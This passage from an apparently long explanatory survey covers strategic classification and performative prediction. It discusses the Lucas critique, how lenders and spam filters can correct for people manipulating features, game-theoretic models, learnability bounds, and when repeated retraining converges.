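| Credit history | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
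| Total | | | | 4.1 | 2.05 |

Every score is 4.1 too high, so the lender can remove the whole error by lowering the intercept by 4.1. Each applicant then gets the score their true features would have produced. The ranking was correct even before this change, because everyone's score had risen by the same amount.

Each applicant has spent 2.05 and gained nothing. But an applicant who stopped alone would be worse off, saving 2.05 and losing 4.1 points of score, each worth one unit of cost in this model. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which people keep manipulating data even though it achieves nothing.

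A lender who waits to see which loans are repaid can make this correction without knowing c. The average error will be 4.1, and the lender can subtract it, just as Lucas's forecasters did. But if the lender then raises the weight on unused credit from 2 to 3, applicants will shift that feature by 3, the scores will rise by 9.1, and the old correction will leave them 5 points too high. To predict this before changing the rule, the lender has to know what manipulation costs applicants.

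The right correction also depends on the form of the costs. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a second case, in which the cost depends on the percentage change in a feature. This may be true of company accounts, where a large firm can hide a large sum more easily than a small firm can. People then shift a feature in proportion to its true value, and the statistician has to lower the weight instead of the intercept. If the weight from honest data is 2 and c is 1, the statistician should publish a weight of 1. People respond by doubling the feature, and 1 times the doubled feature equals 2 times the true one.

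Both corrections come from the same procedure. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician calculates how people would respond, alters the training data to match, and checks how well the weights predict the outcomes. The statistician then publishes the set that predicts best. The hard part is finding out the costs, which researchers have tried to do in a field experiment with phone users in Kenya.

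By assumption, the lender's policy in this model does not change the relation between true features and repayment. Manipulation shifts the features the lender observes, but the lender can calculate that shift and undo it, so the relation is still recoverable. Manipulation destroys information only if something prevents the lender from undoing the shift.

### When some people can manipulate more easily than others

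Now suppose half the applicants find unused credit harder to change, with c = 4 instead of 1. They shift it by 0.5, which adds 1 to their scores. With the 0.1 from credit history, their scores are 1.1 too high, while the other half's are still 4.1 too high. The average error is 2.6. If the lender lowers the intercept by 2.6, scores are right on average, but they are 1.5 too low for the applicants with c = 4 and 1.5 too high for the rest.

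The lender can't remove these errors without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The errors also change the ranking, because an applicant who deserves a 5 and can manipulate the score easily gets 6.5, while one who deserves a 7 and finds this harder gets 5.5. A high figure for unused credit could now come from either a reliable borrower or a skilled manipulator.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this mixture in general in *Muddled Information*. In their model, people differ in their *natural action* (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and their *gaming ability*. Observers see only a single action that reflects both. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

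One observer can therefore make data less useful to another. If landlords start to use the lender's credit score, applicants have more to gain from raising it, and the score may become less informative for the lender even if the lender changes nothing.

One response is to give the manipulable feature less weight. In the lender's case, the errors of plus and minus 1.5 are proportional to the square of the weight, so halving the weight on unused credit from 2 to 1 would cut them to about 0.4. But real differences in unused credit would then count for too little. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows how to balance these two effects. In its main numerical example, people vary as much in gaming ability as in the trait of interest, and the two are unrelated. The table adds the average squared error for each weight under the paper's formula, scaled so that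 ignoring the data gives an error of 1.

| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| From honest past data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| To minimise error, allowing for people's response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who overlooks manipulation does no better here than one who has no data. Refitting the rule to the manipulated data recovers most of the loss. Lowering the weight to 0.59 helps a little more, because less manipulation leaves the data more informative. Keeping it there takes some discipline, because once people have responded to that weight, a fresh analysis of the data would give about 0.74, and switching to that would bring the manipulation back. Competition makes this harder, since a bank that underuses its data is at a disadvantage to one that uses it fully.

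Frankel and Kartik show that committing to the lower weight can help far more when the people with the least of the desired trait are also the best at gaming. This may be true of sellers who offer low-quality goods and pay for fake reviews.

The advice reverses if the designer cares enough about gaming ability for its own sake. The best weight is then higher than the one that refitting would reach. A college, for example, might want students who are good at preparing for tests, because the same skill helps them later. Information can also be lost when everyone is equally good at gaming. If a test has a maximum mark and many people reach it, nobody can tell them apart by their marks.

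### Ridge and lasso penalties

Statisticians often shrink a model's weights for a different reason. With many features and limited data, some large weights will reflect chance patterns, so the fitting procedure adds a penalty for the size of the weights. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of their squares, and *lasso* the sum of their absolute values.

Hennessy and Goodhart show that these penalties also limit the bias from manipulation. If every feature has the same manipulation cost c, manipulation adds the sum of the squared weights β², divided by c, to each prediction. Ridge keeps this amount small. With weights of 2 and 1 and c = 1, predictions are 5 too high. Halving both weights reduces the error to 1.25.

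The result for lasso requires effort to rise much more steeply, so that shifting a feature by up to one unit takes almost no effort and shifting it further takes too much to be worthwhile. Everyone then shifts every feature with a nonzero weight by one unit, which raises the prediction by the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of 2 and 1, the prediction rises by 3.

Both penalties are rather crude defences. Ridge treats the weights on unused credit and credit history alike, although in the lender's example a weight on unused credit adds ten times as much bias as the same weight on credit history. When everyone has the same costs, a corrected intercept is also a better defence than the penalty. The penalty does reduce the effort that applicants waste, but a statistician who cares only about accuracy will ignore that benefit and choose a smaller penalty than would be best for society.

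Averaging two models can also reduce the waste. If the models use entirely different features and would each cause the same amount of manipulation, averaging them halves what people spend on it. Each feature then has half the weight and people spend a quarter as much manipulating it, but they manipulate the features of both models.

Frankel and Kartik's reason for shrinking weights is that applicants differ in their ability to game the lender's decision. This reason would remain even if the lender had unlimited data and no longer needed ridge or lasso to avoid fitting chance patterns.

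### How much does the critique matter in practice?

The logic of the Lucas critique is hard to dispute, but the size of the effect is an empirical question. Some of the effects Lucas calculated were large, including one for an investment tax credit. Standard estimates assumed that firms would regard the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to disappear has a reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one, Lucas put the effect at about 4.5 times the standard estimate, or probably somewhat less if investment takes time to adjust. This assumes that firms know the pattern and respond to it fully, which is uncertain.

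Economists who looked for the effect in real data often failed to find it. Ericsson and Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), reviewed the literature that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered empirically. Rudebusch, in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), asked why relations fitted to past data often passed tests for stability even though American monetary policy seemed to have changed over the decades. Rudebusch argued that the policy changes had been fairly modest, and that in plausible models with forward-looking people, changes of that size barely alter the fitted relations.

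In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique held by construction and found that a standard test could not reliably detect it in samples of realistic size. A relation that passes such a test may therefore still change when policy does.

The lender's example helps to reconcile these findings. Manipulation of credit history works the same way as manipulation of unused credit, but it adds only 0.1 to the score, which would be very hard to detect in noisy data. Whether the critique matters depends on how much weight a feature has and how hard it is to change, and both differ greatly between a national economy and a content filter. Changing a hashtag takes a few keystrokes, and Instagram's users produced hundreds of variants of 17 tags. Firms can't change their investment plans that easily. Weak effects in macroeconomic data are therefore poor evidence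 that the effects on a filter will also be weak.

### Are the "deep" parameters stable?

Following Lucas, economists build models from *deep parameters*, such as people's preferences and the available technology, which they hope stay fixed when policy changes. In the lender's example, the deep parameter is c, the cost of shifting a feature, which is supposed to stay the same when the lender changes the weight on that feature.

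Haavelmo had already cautioned that any set of basic relations might itself follow from something more basic, so autonomy is always a matter of degree, and finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition as well as logic. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon's argument that Lucas's own method is open to the Lucas critique. The method compares one fixed policy with another. But if people know that a government can switch between policies, they will take the chance of a switch into account, and will behave differently under either policy than if they thought it permanent. Grossman's answer is to model the government's choices as well.

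Manipulation costs can also change once a rule is in use, because a rule that matters to enough people creates a market for ways around it. Chinese video creators can already use commercial tools that check captions for risky words. If a new service halved the cost of shifting unused credit, from c = 1 to c = 0.5, that feature would add 8 points to each score instead of 4. A lender still subtracting 4.1 would overestimate every applicant by about 4 points.

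Deep parameters are still useful. Haavelmo's practical aim was to find relations that hold under the changes most likely to happen, and the cost of manipulating a feature will often stay the same when the lender adjusts a weight, even if it changes eventually. The lender should measure that cost again from time to time, starting with unused credit, because if the cost of shifting credit history also halved, each score would rise by only another 0.1.

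## How is the contest between classifier and evader modelled, and what can be learned?

The lender in the previous section gave each applicant a score, and every extra point was worth the same. Most filters and many lenders make a yes-or-no decision instead, so someone far below the pass mark has no reason to try, someone above it has no reason to do more, and people a little below it want to get just over it. Computer scientists have modelled this as a game since 2004, starting with spam. The recommendations from these models depend largely on who moves first and what each side knows.

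### Two games about spam

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) begins with an ordinary spam filter trained on undisguised mail. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The spammer knows the filter completely and assumes that it will not change. For each message the filter would block, the spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets it through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and gains, works out what spam will look like after these changes, and builds a new filter to detect it.

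To judge a message x′, the new filter needs the probability that a piece of spam ends up looking like x′. If A(x) is the spammer's best disguise for an original message x, this is

P(x′ after disguise | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x with A(x) = x′.

A message becomes suspicious if it barely passes the old filter and contains the words a spammer would have added to get it through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking one legitimate message was treated as ten times as bad as missing one spam message.

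| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The new filter did about as well as if nobody had disguised anything, and it blocked at most one legitimate message. These are best-case results, because the simulated spammer did exactly what the filter's owner expected.

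A spammer can test messages against whatever filter is in use, so the spammer usually moves last. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore models the contest as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a rule and the other responds. The learner commits to a filter, and the senders see it and then change their messages.

Brückner and Scheffer compare this with two other approaches. One assumes that the spammer wants to harm the filter as much as possible, which is too pessimistic because spammers want money, not filtering errors for their own sake. The other looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. This suits a game in which both sides choose at the same time, but a filter designed this way can fail badly if the spammer has probed it, or if there are several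 equilibria and the two sides choose different ones.

To judge a candidate filter in the Stackelberg game, the learner has to work out how senders would respond to it. This nests one optimization problem inside another, and such problems are hard to solve even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by making a sender's cost grow with the square of the distance that a message moves. The sender's best response is then to move the message in the direction that lowers the filter's suspicion score fastest. With a suitable description of what senders gain, this leaves a single problem that standard software can handle, although the solution it finds may be only a local optimum.

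The filters were trained on 400 messages at a time from the oldest part of four email collections, then tested on later mail, some of it from years afterwards. One Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It did better than a filter based on a Nash equilibrium in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. Allowing for spammers' responses helped a good deal, but the assumption about who moves first made little difference. The advantage over logistic regression shrank with more training data and mostly vanished on a collection covering only a few months. The game-based filters coped better with real drift, but the senders had been responding to the filters of their day, so the tests don't show whether these filters would hold up once spammers could study them.

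### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, extend the spam game to people who are not the classifier's enemies. In their example, pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The two sides' interests can still coincide, because a good pupil and a good school both gain if the school admits the pupil.

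Their two players are called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, and Contestant then decides which features to present. If x is a person's true features and c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of presenting x′ instead, the *best response* is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and 0 if it does not. Someone whom the classifier already accepts changes nothing. Someone it rejects moves to the cheapest version that it accepts, provided this costs less than 1, and otherwise stays put.

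Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to match the true label of x as often as possible. In the simplest version of the game, both players know the costs, the population and the true labels. In a more realistic version, Jury knows the costs but has only a sample of labelled examples. In both versions, Contestant knows the classifier. Hardt and colleagues prefer this assumption to relying on secrecy, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot about a rule from its decisions.

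### A threshold example

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by d reduces that benefit by 5d, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.2. If the institution posts a threshold of 0.5, everyone with a true score above 0.3 gets in. If it posts 0.7, it admits exactly the qualified applicants, but those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.7 benefit less because they have to raise their scores to get in.

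| Posted threshold | True scores admitted | Wrong decisions | Average cost of passing for the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | above 0.5 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | above 0.6 | 10% | 0.45 |

The threshold of 0.7 would be too strict if nobody responded to it, since it would reject two-fifths of the qualified applicants.

Raising the threshold doesn't reduce manipulation in this example. Wherever it is set, the fifth of applicants just below it pay an average of 0.5 each. At a threshold of 0.5, these applicants are all unqualified. Raising it to 0.7 gives the institution perfect accuracy, but the applicants who pay are then all qualified.

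### Who pays for accuracy?

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column of the table the *social burden*. It is the average cost to qualified people of passing, whether or not they choose to. For a broad class of costs, they prove that an institution can do better than the ordinary threshold (0.5 here) only by increasing the social burden. The Stackelberg solution, 0.7, has the highest accuracy and also the highest burden of any threshold worth considering, because a higher threshold would reduce accuracy and increase the burden.

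An institution could reasonably stop in between, since moving from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people in greatest need may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would hurt them, but each accepted false claim uses up resources needed elsewhere.

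Nash equilibria allow some of the same compromise. With a threshold of 0.6, everyone with a true score between 0.4 and 0.6 presents a score of exactly 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the institution gains nothing by rejecting them all. In this example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is a Nash equilibrium, and all except 0.7 impose a lower burden than the Stackelberg solution.

Now add a second group of the same size with the same true scores, for whom raising a score by d costs 10d. They can afford to raise it by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 shuts out their qualified members between 0.5 and 0.6, who are a fifth of all the qualified people in the group. The social burden on this group is 0.4, twice that on the first. In general, if one group pays κ times as much as another that is otherwise identical, the gap between their burdens is

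(κ − 1) × the burden on the group with lower costs.

Anything that raises the burden on the first group therefore widens the gap.

A threshold of 0.6 would make no errors in the second group, but would admit unqualified members of the first with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, because they can manipulate their scores more easily. Raising it to 0.7 would avoid those errors but reject some qualified members of the second group. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 gets 5% of decisions wrong overall, so an institution that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.6, although the social burden on both groups is four times as high at 0.7. Using 0.7 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would remove the errors, if the institution knew who belonged to which group and was allowed to use that information.

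Groups can also differ in their scores. A case study in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* uses 301,536 real American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between the groups even if each extra point is equally hard for both to gain. The difficulty of gaining a point is an assumption, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

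### When can anyone compute the best rule?

With one score and one threshold, finding the best rule is easy. With many features, the difficulty depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs that they call *separable*:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

The cost of changing features has two parts, one that depends only on a person's new features and one that depends only on their original features. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. Books fit this description, as do the scores in the threshold example.

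Suppose the least valuable set of features that a classifier accepts is worth 10. Passing is worth 1, so anyone whose own features are worth more than 9 can gain by moving there. Nobody else would gain by moving to any accepted set. The classifier's other decisions make no difference to who gets in, so Jury may as well accept everyone who presents features worth 10 or more. Jury therefore has to search only for one number, rather than through all possible classifiers, and can try each candidate on the labelled examples.

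This method works even when the true rule is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, but only in the sense that it comes close to the best result anyone could achieve against people who respond to the rule, and that result may be poor. If the features that are hardest to fake have little to do with success at school, the best possible rule may hardly improve on admitting everybody. A designer also can't use any distinction that people can cross without effort or expense.

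Other costs can make the problem intractable. Suppose that for each set of features, there is a list of other sets from which people would find it worthwhile to switch. Accepting a set lets in everyone on its list, qualified or not, and the lists overlap, so Jury can't decide on each set separately. Hardt and colleagues show that choosing the best combination of sets to accept is NP-hard, even if Jury knows every true label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. An efficient method for this problem would also solve a huge range of others that have no known efficient solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption about complexity, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, roughly one that no small change would improve.

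These results concern the worst case. The 2015 proof is also about coming within a very small margin of the best accuracy, one that shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that always gets within, say, 5 percentage points. The method of Hardt and colleagues still works in an intermediate case, where people have k different ways to change their features, each with its own separable cost, and use whichever has the lowest cost. The data it needs grow moderately with k, but the computing time grows exponentially.

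### How much data does a learner need?

Learning theory measures how flexible a class of rules is by its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can be set to accept or reject any one applicant, but no threshold accepts the lower-scoring of two applicants and rejects the higher-scoring one. A more flexible class needs more examples, because it can fit a small sample perfectly and still misclassify new cases.

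A simple class of classifiers can fit more patterns when people respond to the classifier. Suppose there are ten job applicants and 1,024 certificates, one for each possible group of applicants, including the empty group. Only the members of a group can obtain its certificate, and each applicant may present one. The firm picks a certificate and hires everyone who presents it. If the applicants' certificates were fixed in advance, these rules would have a VC dimension of 1. But when applicants respond to the rule, the firm can hire any group by picking that group's certificate. It can therefore match any pattern of past successes among the ten, so a perfect match is no evidence of how well the rule will judge the next applicant.

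Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that this problem is limited if people's options are. Suppose each person can switch to at most k other sets of features. Any class of rules that is learnable without manipulation is then learnable with it, and the number of examples needed grows only by a factor of about log k. The reason is that a rule's effect on n people depends on how it labels at most n(k + 1) sets of features. A class with VC dimension d can label N points in at most roughly N^d ways, so it can produce all 2ⁿ patterns on n people only if

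2ⁿ ≤ (n(k + 1))^d, or n ≤ d × log₂(n(k + 1)).

Doubling everyone's options therefore adds only about d to the limit on n. In the certificate example, each applicant can obtain 512 certificates, and log₂ 512 is 9, close to the ten applicants the firm can label at will. If options are unlimited, even very simple classes can become impossible to learn.

Manipulation can make learning easier when costs are separable. Once people can manipulate their features, every classifier admits those whose starting features are worth more than some amount, so even a very flexible class of classifiers behaves like a set of thresholds, with a VC dimension of at most 1.

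A filter that has to make decisions while it learns faces a harder task. The usual measure of this difficulty is the *Littlestone dimension*. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024), which extends the idea to people who respond, explains that this is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case, when cases arrive one at a time and some rule in the class is always right. Cohen and colleagues find that responses multiply this number by about log k, where k is the number of possible changes, if the learner sees each person's original features before choosing a rule. A mortgage lender may be in this position if customers state their income when they first ask about rates. If the learner sees the features only after people have changed them, the factor is about k. With 1,000 possible changes, the number of mistakes might be 10 times as high if the learner sees the original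 features first and 1,000 times as high if it doesn't, ignoring constants.

The larger factor applies to most content filters, because they receive only the finished message and can't tell what its writer would otherwise have written. Cohen and colleagues proved that learners that make no random choices can't avoid this factor. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies what learners can achieve with random choices.

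All of these guarantees are relative to the best rule in the learner's class. If every ivory seller could disguise a listing perfectly and without any drawback, the filter might quickly learn the best available rule and still be useless.

### What if the costs are wrong?

*Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) points out that most research on strategic classification assumes the learner knows exactly how people will respond, usually because it knows their costs. Measuring real costs takes experiments, but the threshold example shows roughly how much a mistake about them matters. The table shows the share of wrong decisions when an institution posts a threshold of 0.7 because it believes that raising a score by d costs 5d, and when it ignores manipulation and posts 0.5.

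| True cost of raising a score by d | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5d | 20% | 40% |
| 5d | 0% | 20% |
| 10d | 10% | 10% |
| So high that nobody does it | 20% | 0% |

Correcting for manipulation leaves the institution no worse off than ignoring it, even if the correction is off by a factor of two in either direction. But correcting does harm when hardly anyone manipulates.

Hardt and colleagues found similar tolerance with 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Removing a web address loses a lot because the address may be the whole point of the message, while changing the number of words loses almost nothing. They then simulated spammers whose true losses differed from these estimates. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even with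 a fairly small amount of gaming. The test checked only one of the model's assumptions, however, because the simulated spammers still responded perfectly to the classifier.

An institution can also raise the cost of manipulation. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a way to do this. Suppose the institution in the threshold example checks one applicant in ten and imposes a penalty of 5 on anyone who has altered a score, qualified or not. This adds an expected penalty of 0.5 to manipulation, so nobody raises a score by more than 0.1, and a threshold of 0.6 is enough to admit only the qualified. But qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 still have to alter their scores and risk the penalty to get in.

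### Do people respond perfectly?

The standard model also assumes that people know the rule. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic for attackers and studied how much an attacker could find out. They showed that an outsider can learn enough to evade at least simple linear classifiers. Perfect knowledge is therefore a sensible worst case for a determined spammer, but a poor description of TikTok's creators, who guess at the rule.

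Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that people respond imperfectly even when the rule is public. If everyone in the threshold example responded perfectly to a threshold of 0.7, a fifth of applicants would present exactly 0.7 and nobody would present a score between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper looks for such patterns in earlier research. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cut-off for good loan terms, and restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Marks in New York's high school exit exams did pile up just above the pass mark, but this was because teachers were adjusting them, and the pile disappeared after reforms to marking.

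The teachers knew the cut-off and could set the mark themselves, so perfect response describes them well. It doesn't describe students, borrowers or restaurants, because they have much less control over the result. The credit-score evidence is weaker than the rest, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, because lenders use different cut-offs and also consider other information.

Conclusions that assume perfect response are also fragile. A classifier has *performative stability* if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. When everyone responds perfectly, 0.7 is stable, because nobody presents a score slightly below it and the institution gains nothing by lowering it. But suppose one applicant in ten never responds. The only applicants who present scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are then people who don't respond, and they are all qualified, so the best threshold for the data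 is 0.5. Once the institution adopts it, unqualified people raise their scores to 0.5, and the best threshold is higher again. No threshold is stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stability can break down in this way however small the share of people who don't respond.

In a proposed model called *noisy response*, each person responds perfectly to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. Suppose half the applicants think the threshold is 0.05 lower than it is, and the other half think it is 0.05 higher. With a posted threshold of 0.7, the first half aim for 0.65 and fail unless their true score is already at least 0.7. The others aim for 0.75, which they can reach if their true score is above 0.55. As a result, 12.5% of decisions are wrong. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 would reduce this to 7.5% and place a lower burden on qualified applicants.

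Jagadeesan and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Thresholds that allow for noisy responses are less strict than those designed for perfect ones. Stable classifiers also exist again, because a small change in the rule no longer makes many people change their behaviour at once. The model assumes that people's mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But lists of supposedly sensitive words circulated among Chinese video creators, and mistakes that people copy from one another don't average out.

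### What if the response changes the label?

The models described so far treat every response as disguise. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) instead assumes that every response is improvement and that the relation between features and labels stays the same.

This reverses the advice in the threshold example. An applicant who goes from 0.3 to 0.5 is now qualified, so a threshold of 0.5 admits everyone who started above 0.3 and makes no mistakes. A threshold of 0.7 gives people who start below 0.5 no reason to improve, because they can't reach it, and makes those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 improve more than the job requires.

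## Does repeated retraining settle down?

To design a classifier that anticipates people's responses, an operator has to know how much effort or money those responses take. Operators who don't know this usually deploy a classifier, wait for people to react, train a new one on the resulting data, and repeat. Whether this process settles depends mainly on how much the data change each time the classifier changes.

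### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. If a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid a road they expect to be slow. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

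In performative prediction, each model θ produces its own distribution of cases, D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers, such as weights, that define the model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, meaning the penalty for its error, the *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk, which accounts for both effects. In strategic classification, this is the Stackelberg solution. A *stable point* (a performatively stable model) has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

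*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of the original examples to loans. Each applicant has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The bank predicts that the applicant will repay with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. μ is the difference the feature would make without the prediction's influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects repayment. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows both when μ and ε are 0.2.

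| Model | θ | Repayment if X = +1 (predicted / actual) | Repayment if X = −1 (predicted / actual) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% / 77% | 17% / 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, so they are wrong on average, but they push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The bank's error falls partly because some applicants become less likely to repay, so "optimal" refers only to the bank's accuracy. The bank would also have to avoid retraining, because refitting to the optimal model's data gives 0.27, and further rounds lead back to 0.25.

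Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that an institution can do even better by publishing one model and using another. If the bank published a θ of 1 but used 0.4, and applicants responded to the published value, the bank's average squared error would fall to 0.09.

### When retraining converges

Suppose a navigation app predicts how many minutes slower than usual a road will be. If it predicts θ, some drivers avoid the road, and the average delay becomes 10 − 0.5θ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, so each retraining sets θ to the average delay under the previous prediction. The table also shows a case where drivers react more strongly and the average delay is 10 − 1.2θ.

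| Retraining | Forecast if the delay is 10 − 0.5θ | Forecast if the delay is 10 − 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | −4.88 |
| Stable point | 6.67 | 4.55 |

Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from the stable point when the reaction is the weaker one. With the stronger reaction, a stable forecast of 4.55 exists, but each retraining increases the distance from it by a fifth.

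Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence, which uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model does. If two models are a distance r apart, turning one model's data into the other's means moving the cases by an average of at most εr.
- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case or the model moves by one unit.
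- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit that the model moves. A high γ means that the loss has a sharply defined minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

To see why, take two models a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βεr. A slope difference of that size can move the minimum by at most βεr/γ, because the slope rises by at least γ per unit. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model.

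For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. Of the two forecasts, one has a sensitivity of 0.5, which is below the limit, and the other has a sensitivity of 1.2, which is above it. Convergence slows as ε approaches the limit. Starting from 0, the forecast takes 10 retrainings to get within 0.01 of the stable point when ε is 0.5, and 122 when ε is 0.95.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. Outcomes that jump when a prediction crosses a threshold are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, where pupils qualify for extra help if their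 predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the graduation rate jumps at that point. A filter that removes every post above a certain score could cause similar jumps.

### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset. A simulated bank used ten features to predict who would default. Applicants could change three of them, including the number of open credit lines. They shifted each of the three by ε times its weight in the bank's model, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. These changes did not affect their true chance of default.

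Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the stable point was close to the optimal one at a small ε, and the model swung back and forth at a large ε. Perdomo and colleagues also tried taking one small training step per round instead of retraining fully. This also settled for small values of ε, even though none of them met the theorem's condition for that method, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. Because the simulated applicants followed a formula exactly, the simulation tests the mathematics but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

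### Stable but inaccurate

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal points are close together when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise, the two points can be far apart, even if retraining converges quickly. Kabra and Patel (2024) show this in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* for a model that affects how much outcomes vary.

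Suppose the average delay is still 10 − 0.5θ, but higher forecasts also make traffic more erratic, so that the standard deviation is 1 + 1.5θ. Retraining still leads to a forecast of 6.67, which matches the average delay but has an average squared error of 121. A forecast of 3 is 5.5 minutes too low on average, but its average squared error is only 60.5 because delays vary much less. Retraining can't find this forecast because it treats the variation in the latest data as fixed.

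Kabra and Patel also show that retraining never quite settles if each round uses the same number of new cases. With 100 trips per round and a constant standard deviation of 3 minutes, the forecast would keep varying around 6.67 minutes with a standard deviation of about 0.35. This is only slightly more than the 0.3 expected from averaging 100 trips without feedback, so the problem is minor unless data are scarce. Increasing the number of trips with each round, or making smaller and smaller updates, removes the variation.

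### Slow reactions and memory

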